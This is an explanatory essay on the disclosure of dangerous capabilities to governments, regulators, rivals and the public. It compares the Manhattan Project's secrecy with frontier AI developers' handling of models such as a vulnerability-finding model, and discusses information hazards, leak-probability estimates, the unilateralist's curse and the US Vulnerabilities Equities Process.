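# Disclosing dangerous capabilities to governments, regulators and successors: who should be told and what

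## What is there to disclose, and who might be told?

A dangerous capability is an ability of a technology or an AI model that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or lost control of it. Disclosure means sharing knowledge about the capability with someone who does not have that knowledge. The holder is the person or organisation that has the knowledge and decides whether to share it. The recipient may be a head of government, an agency, a legislator, an ally, a rival, a successor or the public. Holders usually tell some people part of what they know, and most disputes over disclosure are about whom they should tell or what they should share.

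### The bomb and the frontier model

The older of the two main cases is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and in September appointed Leslie Groves, then a colonel, to head the effort, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history from OSTI, the US government's scientific information office. The project employed 130,000 workers at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. Firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide operated the plants, but the government ran the project. President Franklin Roosevelt had demanded "absolute secrecy" when he authorised it in March 1942, and the historian Alex Wellerstein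 explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project.

Frontier AI developers are private companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Each company keeps its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Its staff usually see the results of capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do, including what it could do for an attacker) before any official does. Two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, also test models, but CAISI does so under voluntary agreements with the developers. Governments therefore learn about a new model largely from its maker. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in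 June 2026, it presented its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

Companies also make many of the decisions that follow. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described alarm among staff at both companies about models that outsiders have not seen.

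The main difference between the cases is who owns the secret. In 1945 the American state owned it and decided which of its own officers, legislators and allies would share it, whereas in 2026 AI companies own it and the state is one of the parties waiting to be told. A president could order Groves to open his files. American pre-release review of AI models is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that neither side has to say whether a company took part. A company also has customers and competitors to consider, which Groves did not. The contrast is weaker for the earliest nuclear years, when private persons briefly held the secret too. The historian of science Shapin points out that the physicists who discovered the possibility of a chain reaction in the late 1930s voluntarily tried to keep some of it secret.

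### Six kinds of content

*Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945), a memorandum of 23 April to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, covers nearly everything that the holder of a dangerous capability can disclose. It contains six kinds of information: existence, capability level, method, safeguards, incidents and plans.

Existence is the fact that something can be done, or that someone has done it. Groves told Stimson that the country would have "a weapon of tremendous power". Capability level is how strong the thing is. For the atomic bomb, this was an expected yield of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and possibly 100,000 for later bombs; for an AI model, it is a set of evaluation results. Method is how the holder achieved it. Groves described three ways of separating uranium-235 from natural uranium, the graphite pile that turns uranium into plutonium, and two bomb designs, one that fires a piece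 of uranium into another and one that crushes a small plutonium sphere with explosives. An AI developer's method consists of its architecture, data and training techniques. Sharing model weights goes further than any description of the method, because the recipient can run the model without learning how to build one.

Safeguards are the measures that protect a capability from theft, misuse or accident. Groves's safeguards included isolated sites, a ban on using words such as "plutonium" outside the project, and reports to the president that were returned to a single store after being read. An AI developer's safeguards include monitoring, customer screening and protection of the weights. Incidents are things that have gone wrong, including near misses. Groves reported that the implosion bomb had run into scientific difficulties that his staff could not yet solve, and that Russian agents had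 sought details of the project since early 1943. Plans are what the holder of a capability intends to do next. Groves expected the first gun-type bomb around 1 August 1945 and named Japan as the target. An AI developer's plans cover its next training run, its release dates and its internal deployment, meaning its own use of a model it has not released.

A holder can tell different people different amounts of the same secret, as Roosevelt's government did with the atomic bomb project. By Groves's account, seven members of Congress learned the project's general purposes, because Congress had to vote the money. The government shared more with Britain. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two governments would exchange information fully in the fields where both were working, but neither had to share details of design, construction and operation.

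Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a similar division for AI. Developers would share details of how they build and deploy their models only with governments. They would share information about risks, harms and mitigations with governments, independent experts, and other developers that report in turn. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave as its designers intend is both part of how the model is built and a safeguard, so it is unclear who should get it. Incident reports raise the same problem, since it can be hard to explain a break-in without explaining how to repeat it.

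### What each recipient can do

A head of government can direct agencies and decide whether to use a capability, pay for more of it or negotiate over it, but will rarely be able to check a technical claim without help. Security agencies can harden government networks and look for the same capability abroad, but they may also want it for themselves. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding software flaws. When Anthropic announced it, a person familiar with the thinking of several US intelligence agencies told Defense One (2026) that the agencies wanted secure code and "to use AI to find network vulnerabilities as well", without specifying whose networks.

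Regulators can test a model, attach conditions to its release or, where the law allows, stop it. Kolt and colleagues argue that any government recipient needs the security to keep the information from leaking, the competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. They expect governments to need considerable time to develop all of these, and suggest that cyber and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients in their own fields. Finding the right office is already a problem. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, while the Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported confusion among AI companies about which agency was in charge.

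A legislature can grant or withhold money, hold hearings and change the law, and these powers make holders wary of it. Wellerstein writes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project thought German knowledge of the programme probably could not stop it, whereas Congress could, by cutting the funds or forcing a public debate. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to attack the budget and publicise the rumours he had heard unless Stimson told him the secret. Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave way.

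Allies can contribute scientists, materials and warnings of their own, and can protect themselves, but each ally told is another possible source of leaks. A rival can copy the capability, build a defence against it or agree to limits on it, and the holder cannot choose which. In AI, rivals include competing companies as well as hostile states. A successor inherits decisions that others have prepared. Harry Truman was in this position, since Stimson briefed him on the bomb only after he had become president, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The public can consent or object, and can sometimes protect itself, for instance by installing a software update, but anything disclosed to the public also reaches every rival.

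### Need to know and information hazards

Governments usually share secrets on a need-to-know basis, giving a person secret information only if their task requires it. On the Manhattan Project, Groves enforced this rule through compartments, which are parts of a secret programme open only to named people. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025), he says that each member of the project understood "his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more". According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and only Groves knew the whole project. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) credits the project with setting the template for postwar secret programmes, despite the leak investigations its title refers to.

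People often cite "need to know" as a reason for silence, but the rule also favours telling anyone whose task requires the information. Its weakness is that somebody must already know who needs what, because a person who has never heard of the secret cannot ask for it.

The reason to limit who is told is that spreading true information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it, a risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) calls an information hazard. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even from published facts, because an adversary faces countless ways of doing harm and any hint about which are potent shortens the search. Disclosing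 a method therefore tends to create data hazards, and disclosing that a capability exists tends to create idea hazards. A loud public warning may create an attention hazard without revealing anything new.

An adversary can also learn from silence. Bostrom notes that clumsy concealment suggests the hidden thing is valuable. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov worked out just from the absence of new papers on fission that a bomb programme was under way, as Wellerstein recalls in a reply to readers on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

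### "It can be done"

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the most important nuclear secret was the fact that a bomb could be built, although most people would choose the blueprint. He compared research to code-breaking, where the most important thing to know is that the message is not gibberish, since otherwise all the effort may be wasted. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is likewise "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener concluded that the possibility of building the bomb was "the one secret concerning the atomic bomb which might have been kept", and that the Americans had given it away to every potential enemy at once. Scientists elsewhere would need only a few years to do the rest. Shapin agrees that Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret.

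Fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and the other half may be very hard. One reader of Wellerstein's blog claimed that German physicists in British captivity had seen within about a day how easy a uranium bomb would be, once they believed in Hiroshima. Wellerstein answered that they would still have needed highly enriched uranium, which took well over half the project's budget. But he also called it no small matter to develop enrichment before anyone had proved that it could be done. This concedes part of Wiener's case, because proof of success makes it easier to commit the money. The same physicists seem to have been so surprised by the news that they suspected propaganda. Hints of Allied interest in nuclear energy had reached Germany, but not the knowledge that the bomb worked.

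How much the bare fact helps a rival thus depends on what else the rival lacks. The Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore, which Wellerstein considers the main constraint on its programme. For a competing AI company that already has the chips, data and engineers, news that a capability is within reach could be much of what it was missing.

### A model that finds software flaws

A developer might discover that an unreleased model can find serious flaws in widely used software. Something close to this happened in 2026, when Anthropic stated that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. By the time it extended access to about 150 more organisations, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 initial partners had found more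 than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. A company official told Defense One that Anthropic had also briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive uses, including officials at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks.

The individual flaws are easier to handle, because until a repair exists each one concerns almost nobody except whoever maintains the program. The general ability to find them concerns many more people. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that developers send evidence of such abilities to a clearinghouse, an office that receives reports and passes the noteworthy ones to defenders who can act. Somebody must still decide what each recipient gets, and the need-to-know rule suggests roughly the following.

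| Recipient and task | Existence | Capability level | Method | Safeguards | Incidents | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government: set priorities, assign the work | yes | outline | no | outline | serious ones | yes |
| Security agencies: protect state networks, judge when others will catch up | yes | yes | outline | yes | yes | yes |
| Regulators: test the model, set terms for release | yes | yes | outline | yes | yes | yes |
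| Legislature: fund defences, change the law | yes | outline | no | outline | serious ones | outline |
| Allies: protect their own networks | yes | yes | no | outline | those that affect them | release date |
| Rivals: repair their systems, discuss limits | yes | outline | no | outline | those that affect them | outline |
| Successors: take over pending decisions | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
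| Public: install repairs, judge the policy | yes, once repairs are ready | outline | no | outline | serious ones | release date |

No recipient needs the full method, and most need none of it. The method carries the worst data hazard but is also the easiest content to withhold, so fear of exposing its techniques gives a developer no reason to keep quiet about what its model can do. The capability's existence is harder to handle, because every recipient needs to know about it and, if Wiener is right, that knowledge also helps an imitator most. Telling agencies and software maintainers before the public eases the conflict somewhat, because they can start repairs early. But an observant rival might notice a sudden rush of urgent repairs and infer the capability from it, as Flerov inferred a secret bomb project from the lack of published fission research. Anthropic publicly disclosed that the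 ability existed and roughly how strong it was, but restricted access to the model.

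## How can a holder weigh telling against staying silent?

A recipient who needs information may still be the wrong person to tell. An agency that could act on a warning might also leak it, exploit it or start a programme of its own. A holder can compare these possibilities by taking one item of information and one recipient at a time and estimating:

Value of telling = (a × B) − (k × K) − (m × M) − (r × R)

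B is the harm the recipient could prevent, and a is how much telling it raises the chance that it will. K is the harm from the information leaking through this recipient, and k is the chance of that. M is the harm the recipient could do by misusing the information, and m is the chance that it will. R is the harm from a race, in which the recipient or someone watching it hurries to build the same capability, and r is the chance that telling starts one. A race caused by a leak belongs only in K, so that the holder doesn't count it twice. All four probabilities are relative to staying silent, so they shrink if the recipient would soon find out anyway.

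Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to tell a security agency that its unreleased model finds serious software flaws. In this invented example, the agency could prevent 100 units of harm, and telling it raises the chance that it does so by 30 percentage points, an expected benefit of 30 units. Telling also carries an 18% chance of a leak that does 40 units of harm, a 5% chance of misuse that does 100, and a 2% chance of a race that does 200. The expected harm totals about 16 units, so telling has a net benefit of about 14. If the agency is badly run and telling it raises its chance of acting by only 10 points, telling has a net harm of about 6. But if the developer describes only what the model can do and withholds the method, and this halves the harm from a leak or misuse, the expected harm falls to about 10 and telling even the badly run agency roughly breaks even.

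*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) makes a similar comparison for published research. It counts only deliberate misuse and the protection against it, and sets aside structural dangers such as military instability. A race would be one of those structural dangers. The expression also leaves out timing. A holder who stays silent can still tell later but cannot take back a disclosure, which is a reason to wait if better information is coming, unless the harm grows in the meantime.

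### The chance of a leak

If n people know a secret and each independently leaks it with probability p in a year, they all keep it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1% a year, that chance is about 10% for 10 people, 18% for 20 (the figure in the example above) and 39% for 50. Extra years raise the risk in the same way as extra people, so the chance that a secret held by 10 people leaks within five years is also about 39%.

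Each additional person told adds less risk of a leak than the one before. The eleventh adds 0.9 percentage points and the two-hundred-and-first adds 0.13, because by then the secret has probably leaked already. If 200 officials already know, refusing to tell one more legislator does little to protect the secret.

The 1% is only an assumption. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from three secrets that came out. He wanted to test whether something like a faked moon landing could have stayed hidden. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for p.

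| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure. At the FBI's rate the limit is about 42 people, and at 1% a year it is one person. A holder who takes a rate from Grimes can therefore justify telling almost any number of people.

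In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula that holds only for a fixed one. His curves for groups that die off therefore fall after a peak, even though a leaked secret cannot become secret again. The journal's editor accepted the error but replied that the conclusions rested on groups of constant size, which the error does not affect. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used a corrected formula that adds up the risk over time, but kept the old estimate of p.

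The data are a bigger problem than the algebra. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the headcounts were guesses, since the 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. Grimes had chosen large headcounts to get the lowest plausible leak rate. If only 300 people knew of the programme, p would be a hundred times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, pointed out that the sample biases the estimate upward, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the 1% could be too high or too low.

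The formula assumes that people leak independently, which is doubtful because those who share a secret often share an office, a mail server and grievances. If 50 people each have a 1% chance of leaking, but would either all leak or all stay silent, the chance of a leak is 1%, not 39%. Shared risks therefore make a leak less likely than the formula suggests, but more damaging if it happens. The formula underestimates the risk when recipients brief their own staff, because n then grows without the holder's knowledge. Even an accurate list of recipients can omit the person most likely to leak. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith's argument that none of Grimes's secrets was exposed by someone who was in on it. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, discovered the programme as a contractor. Hagen replies that all three whistleblowers at least worked inside the institutions concerned.

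The value of p also changes over time. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, discusses the idea that people expose a secret when they stand to gain much and lose little, and notes that these incentives can change when a new administration takes office. For example, an official who would have lost a great deal by talking may later earn leniency for it.

The risk of a leak also depends on how long the secret must last. If fifty people each have a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the risk over four weeks is about 4%, and four weeks may be all software makers need to prepare a fix.

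### What kinds of harm true information can do

The harm terms depend on the item, and Bostrom's typology of information hazards helps a holder estimate them. It sorts hazards by how the information travels and by what effect it has. Hazards sorted by how the information travels include data, idea and attention hazards, as well as the template hazard, in which an example gives others a pattern to copy, and the signalling hazard, in which an action reveals something hidden about whoever takes it.

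The hazards that Bostrom classifies by effect change different terms in the expression. An enemy hazard arises when information makes an adversary stronger, which raises K and can start a race. Some information tempts whoever receives it, which raises M. For example, an agency that learns of a powerful hacking tool may want to use it. An information-burying hazard arises when irrelevant material makes the relevant part hard to find. A developer can create this hazard by sending a regulator thousands of pages, which lowers a, the chance that the regulator acts.

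An embarrassment hazard is damage to someone's reputation from the release of true facts. It harms the holder but does not endanger the public, and a developer that fears bad publicity has a motive to describe its own embarrassment as a public danger. A holder can guard against this by writing down what it would lose from disclosure separately from what everyone else would lose.

A false alarm can also do harm, though Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* makes clear that it is not an information hazard. If a developer overstates what its model can do, a rival may race to match an ability that nobody has. A holder should therefore ask how sure it is of its own test results before estimating r.

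### When the most optimistic holder decides for everyone

Several laboratories may reach the same result, and each can then publish it without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that in such a group someone will act more often than is best, even if every member cares only about the common good. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

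Suppose five developers have found the same dangerous technique and estimate the value of publishing it at −4, −3, −2, −1 and +1. The average is −1.8, and four of them keep quiet, but the fifth publishes and makes the technique public despite the others' silence. If publishing would in fact do harm, and each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten developers, it is 89%. The formula is the same as the one for leaks, with errors of judgement in place of indiscretion.

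The decision rule affects which mistakes the group makes. The table assumes that each of the five members is wrong 20% of the time, whether publishing is harmful or beneficial, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of publishing when it is harmful | Chance of silence when publishing is beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| The majority decides | 6% | 6% |
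| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose countering the unilateralist's curse with a principle of conformity, which discourages members of a group from acting alone. The members might talk before anyone acts, agree on a procedure such as a vote, or defer to what most of the others think. Talking lets them pool evidence, but it requires them to disclose what they know to each other, which risks leaks. Competing companies may also be unwilling to share this information.

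A developer that cannot consult the others can still take their likely judgments into account. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner has probably paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less. A developer that is alone in favouring publication is in a similar position. Suppose publishing was as likely to be good as bad before anyone judged it, and each of the five developers is right 80% of the time. If one is in favour and four are against, the chance that publishing is good is only 1 in 65. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that the curse affects only agents who ignore their own fallibility. But the calculation requires the developer in favour to know that the other four considered publishing and decided against it, when they may not have found the technique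 yet.

Conformity can block beneficial disclosures, as the table's last row shows. When every holder has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides for everyone, and beneficial disclosures fail as often as harmful ones went ahead when any holder could disclose alone. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, took his concerns about the Tuskegee study to the press after his managers failed to take them seriously. Had he deferred to the people around him, the men in the study might have gone without treatment for longer. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has generally been beneficial, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle.

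Staying silent can also be a unilateral decision. If only one developer knows of a danger and says nothing, it decides for everyone who might have prepared for it, and they cannot object because they do not know. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good argument against publishing a method over the objections of others who know it, but a much weaker one against confidentially warning an agency that can act, since the warning brings one more party into the decision and keeps the method secret.

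### When publication helps defenders

Publication is the extreme case of disclosure because it tells everyone, including attackers. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing for openness because attackers would build such models anyway and defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly to ask whether lessons from disclosing software flaws apply to AI research.

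How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another, and on whether they could use it, given what else they would need. Those who gain most are able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Which groups these are depends on what the holder publishes. An insight helps skilled groups that narrowly missed it, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help those who cannot afford the training.

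Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do, and disregard the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory relied on that argument, all of them would publish, including those that think publication harmful.

Disclosure helps defenders if they did not already know of the problem, if the news leads more people to work on it, and if a good remedy exists that can spread cheaply. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, since a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s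 would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without helping them protect their own, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help a country build shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the weaknesses AI can exploit are often hard to fix, like flaws in locks. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Software that detects fake speech might require someone to monitor private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, so their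 conclusion does not justify secrecy in general.

Work from 2026 keeps most of this reasoning but changes the facts a holder should weigh. AI models now find software flaws themselves, so part of AI misuse now involves flaws that can be patched. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and reported finds stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 in open-source software in early 2026. Attackers are also more likely to obtain the ability without help. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a researcher finding new flaws with Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Both developments make secrecy about the general ability less valuable than it would have been in 2020.

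But disclosure has also become riskier for anyone who is slow to fix flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports data from Google's threat researchers. Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute most of the increase in exploited flaws to ones that were already public, and they think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. An AI agent found one flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group exploited it within four days of its disclosure.

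Even so, attackers have used only about one in 431 flaws disclosed in 2026, so the data do not show that disclosure now favours attackers overall. But they weaken Shevlane and Dafoe's assumption that software is easy to defend because patches spread quickly, since a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. A holder has more reason than before to tell the maintainer early and wait before telling the public.

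### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a standing procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find and the makers do not know about. It can tell the maker, who will repair the flaw, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The White House charter *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, released on 15 November 2017, sets out how officials choose. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, the release followed complaints that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government had withheld.

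The NSA runs the secretariat. An agency submits a flaw and recommends disclosing or restricting it, and other agencies with a stake in the matter (an "equity") have five business days to agree or object. The Equities Review Board then ratifies the recommendation or votes on it. Its members include the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury, Justice, Defense and Commerce, the CIA and the FBI, according to Threatpost. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) also lists the budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the company within seven business days "when possible". No company sits on the board, as the law firm Wiley notes in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*.

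The board weighs four groups of interests: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and military operations; commerce; and relations with other countries. Under defence it asks, for example, how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw and what access it would give them. These questions correspond to B, the harm that a repair would prevent. The intelligence interest adds the holder's own loss, which the expression at the start of this section leaves out. Once the maker repairs a flaw, American spies can no longer rely on it. The agencies that would bear this loss vote on the board, while the companies and users who would suffer an attack depend on officials to speak for them.

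The government has published few results. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered. It lists the number that companies later patched as "unknown". It doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders can't tell what share it disclosed. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, these were the first such figures to become public, although the charter had called for annual reports since 2017. Zero Day also describes loopholes that let agencies keep some flaws out of the review. A classified report gives the congressional intelligence committees the number of flaws excluded this way.

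Another complaint is that the procedure is not set in law. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes one critic as saying "This is policy not law", and that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Congress has since required the annual report by law, which gives legislators some view of the outcome but does not set the criteria.

The number of flaws may be the harder problem. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change to handle the many flaws found with AI. The government disclosed 39 flaws in a year, whereas the first partners to use Mythos Preview found thousands within months. If government agencies start finding flaws at anything near that rate, a board of senior officials cannot debate each one. It would have to set a default, such as disclosure unless an agency objects within a few days, and vote only on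 the exceptions.

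## How do warnings from scientists and employees reach governments?

Scientists and employees often know of a danger before their government does but have no authority to act on it. Between 1934 and 1945, a small group of physicists repeatedly tried to alert governments to the dangers of nuclear weapons. They first warned that someone could build them and later urged the United States to hesitate before using them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from Nazi persecution, took part in most of these attempts.

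### A secret patent and a failed pact

In 1933 Szilard began to wonder whether a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could make a nucleus release two more, so that each reaction would set off others. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented this chain reaction because a patent was the only way a scientist could then restrict the use of his work. Szilard offered the patent to the British government so that secrecy law would cover it, warning of explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned him down in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted in February 1936.

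The Admiralty could do little with the warning, because Szilard had not found an element that would sustain the reaction. Leading British physicists correctly thought his mechanism would not work, and some also suspected that he wanted money. By December 1938 Szilard had given up and written to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that scientists in Germany had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, and he hurriedly reinstated it.

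Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to keep from Germany any finding that fission released neutrons, because it would mean that a chain reaction might be possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen and preparing for it.

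On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on fission. He described the danger but made no definite request, saying only that he might cable later. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had just found the same thing, and Fermi had agreed to delay its papers because Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him.

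How many neutrons each fission releases remained an important secret. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a definite plan to Joliot's colleague Hans Halban. Scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay publishing them while cooperating laboratories exchanged manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that secrecy would work.

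Joliot refused, for several reasons that Weart pieced together from letters and interviews. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia, and they might have found it more plausible coming from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already observed the crucial neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out.

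A similar mistake helped to end the pact in New York. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois about the Columbia results in confidence. When Rabi learned that the man knew of them, he wrongly concluded that they had leaked. George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decided to publish.

On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. Publication thus alerted governments faster than Szilard had, including the German government, from which he had most wanted to keep the research secret.

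A plan much like Szilard's succeeded a year later. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within weeks he controlled what American physicists published on the subject. Unlike Szilard, Breit had an official position, and he promised authors eventual publication with the original date. The timing also helped, since German troops were then overrunning France.

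Pegram had already persuaded Fermi to withhold one measurement, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would work in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

### The letter to Roosevelt

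The physicists first approached the American government through the Navy, soon after the Columbia experiments. Fermi explained uranium to a committee in his usual cautious way. Afterwards a Navy adviser telephoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July 1939 the same adviser told Szilard that the Navy could hardly fund such research but would like to hear about any results.

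By then Szilard had calculated that uranium and graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction. He worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and asked Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians, to warn Belgium. Einstein was willing to write to a Belgian minister, with a copy to the State Department. But Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal, advised Szilard to go straight to the White House and offered to deliver a letter.

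Einstein signed the letter, dated 2 August 1939, warning Roosevelt that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He proposed that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, help them find money and look after the supply of uranium.

Szilard, Teller and their colleague Eugene Wigner heard no news through August and September, and they had decided to give Sachs two more weeks when he finally saw the president in October. Sachs made it possible to deliver the warning, but it also stalled with him for two months. After hearing it, Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and the committee met on 21 October.

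Reaching the president achieved little. At the meeting, the Army's representative said that a new weapon usually takes two wars to prove itself and that morale wins wars anyway. The committee promised $6,000 for graphite and some experiments, but the money did not arrive until the following spring. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

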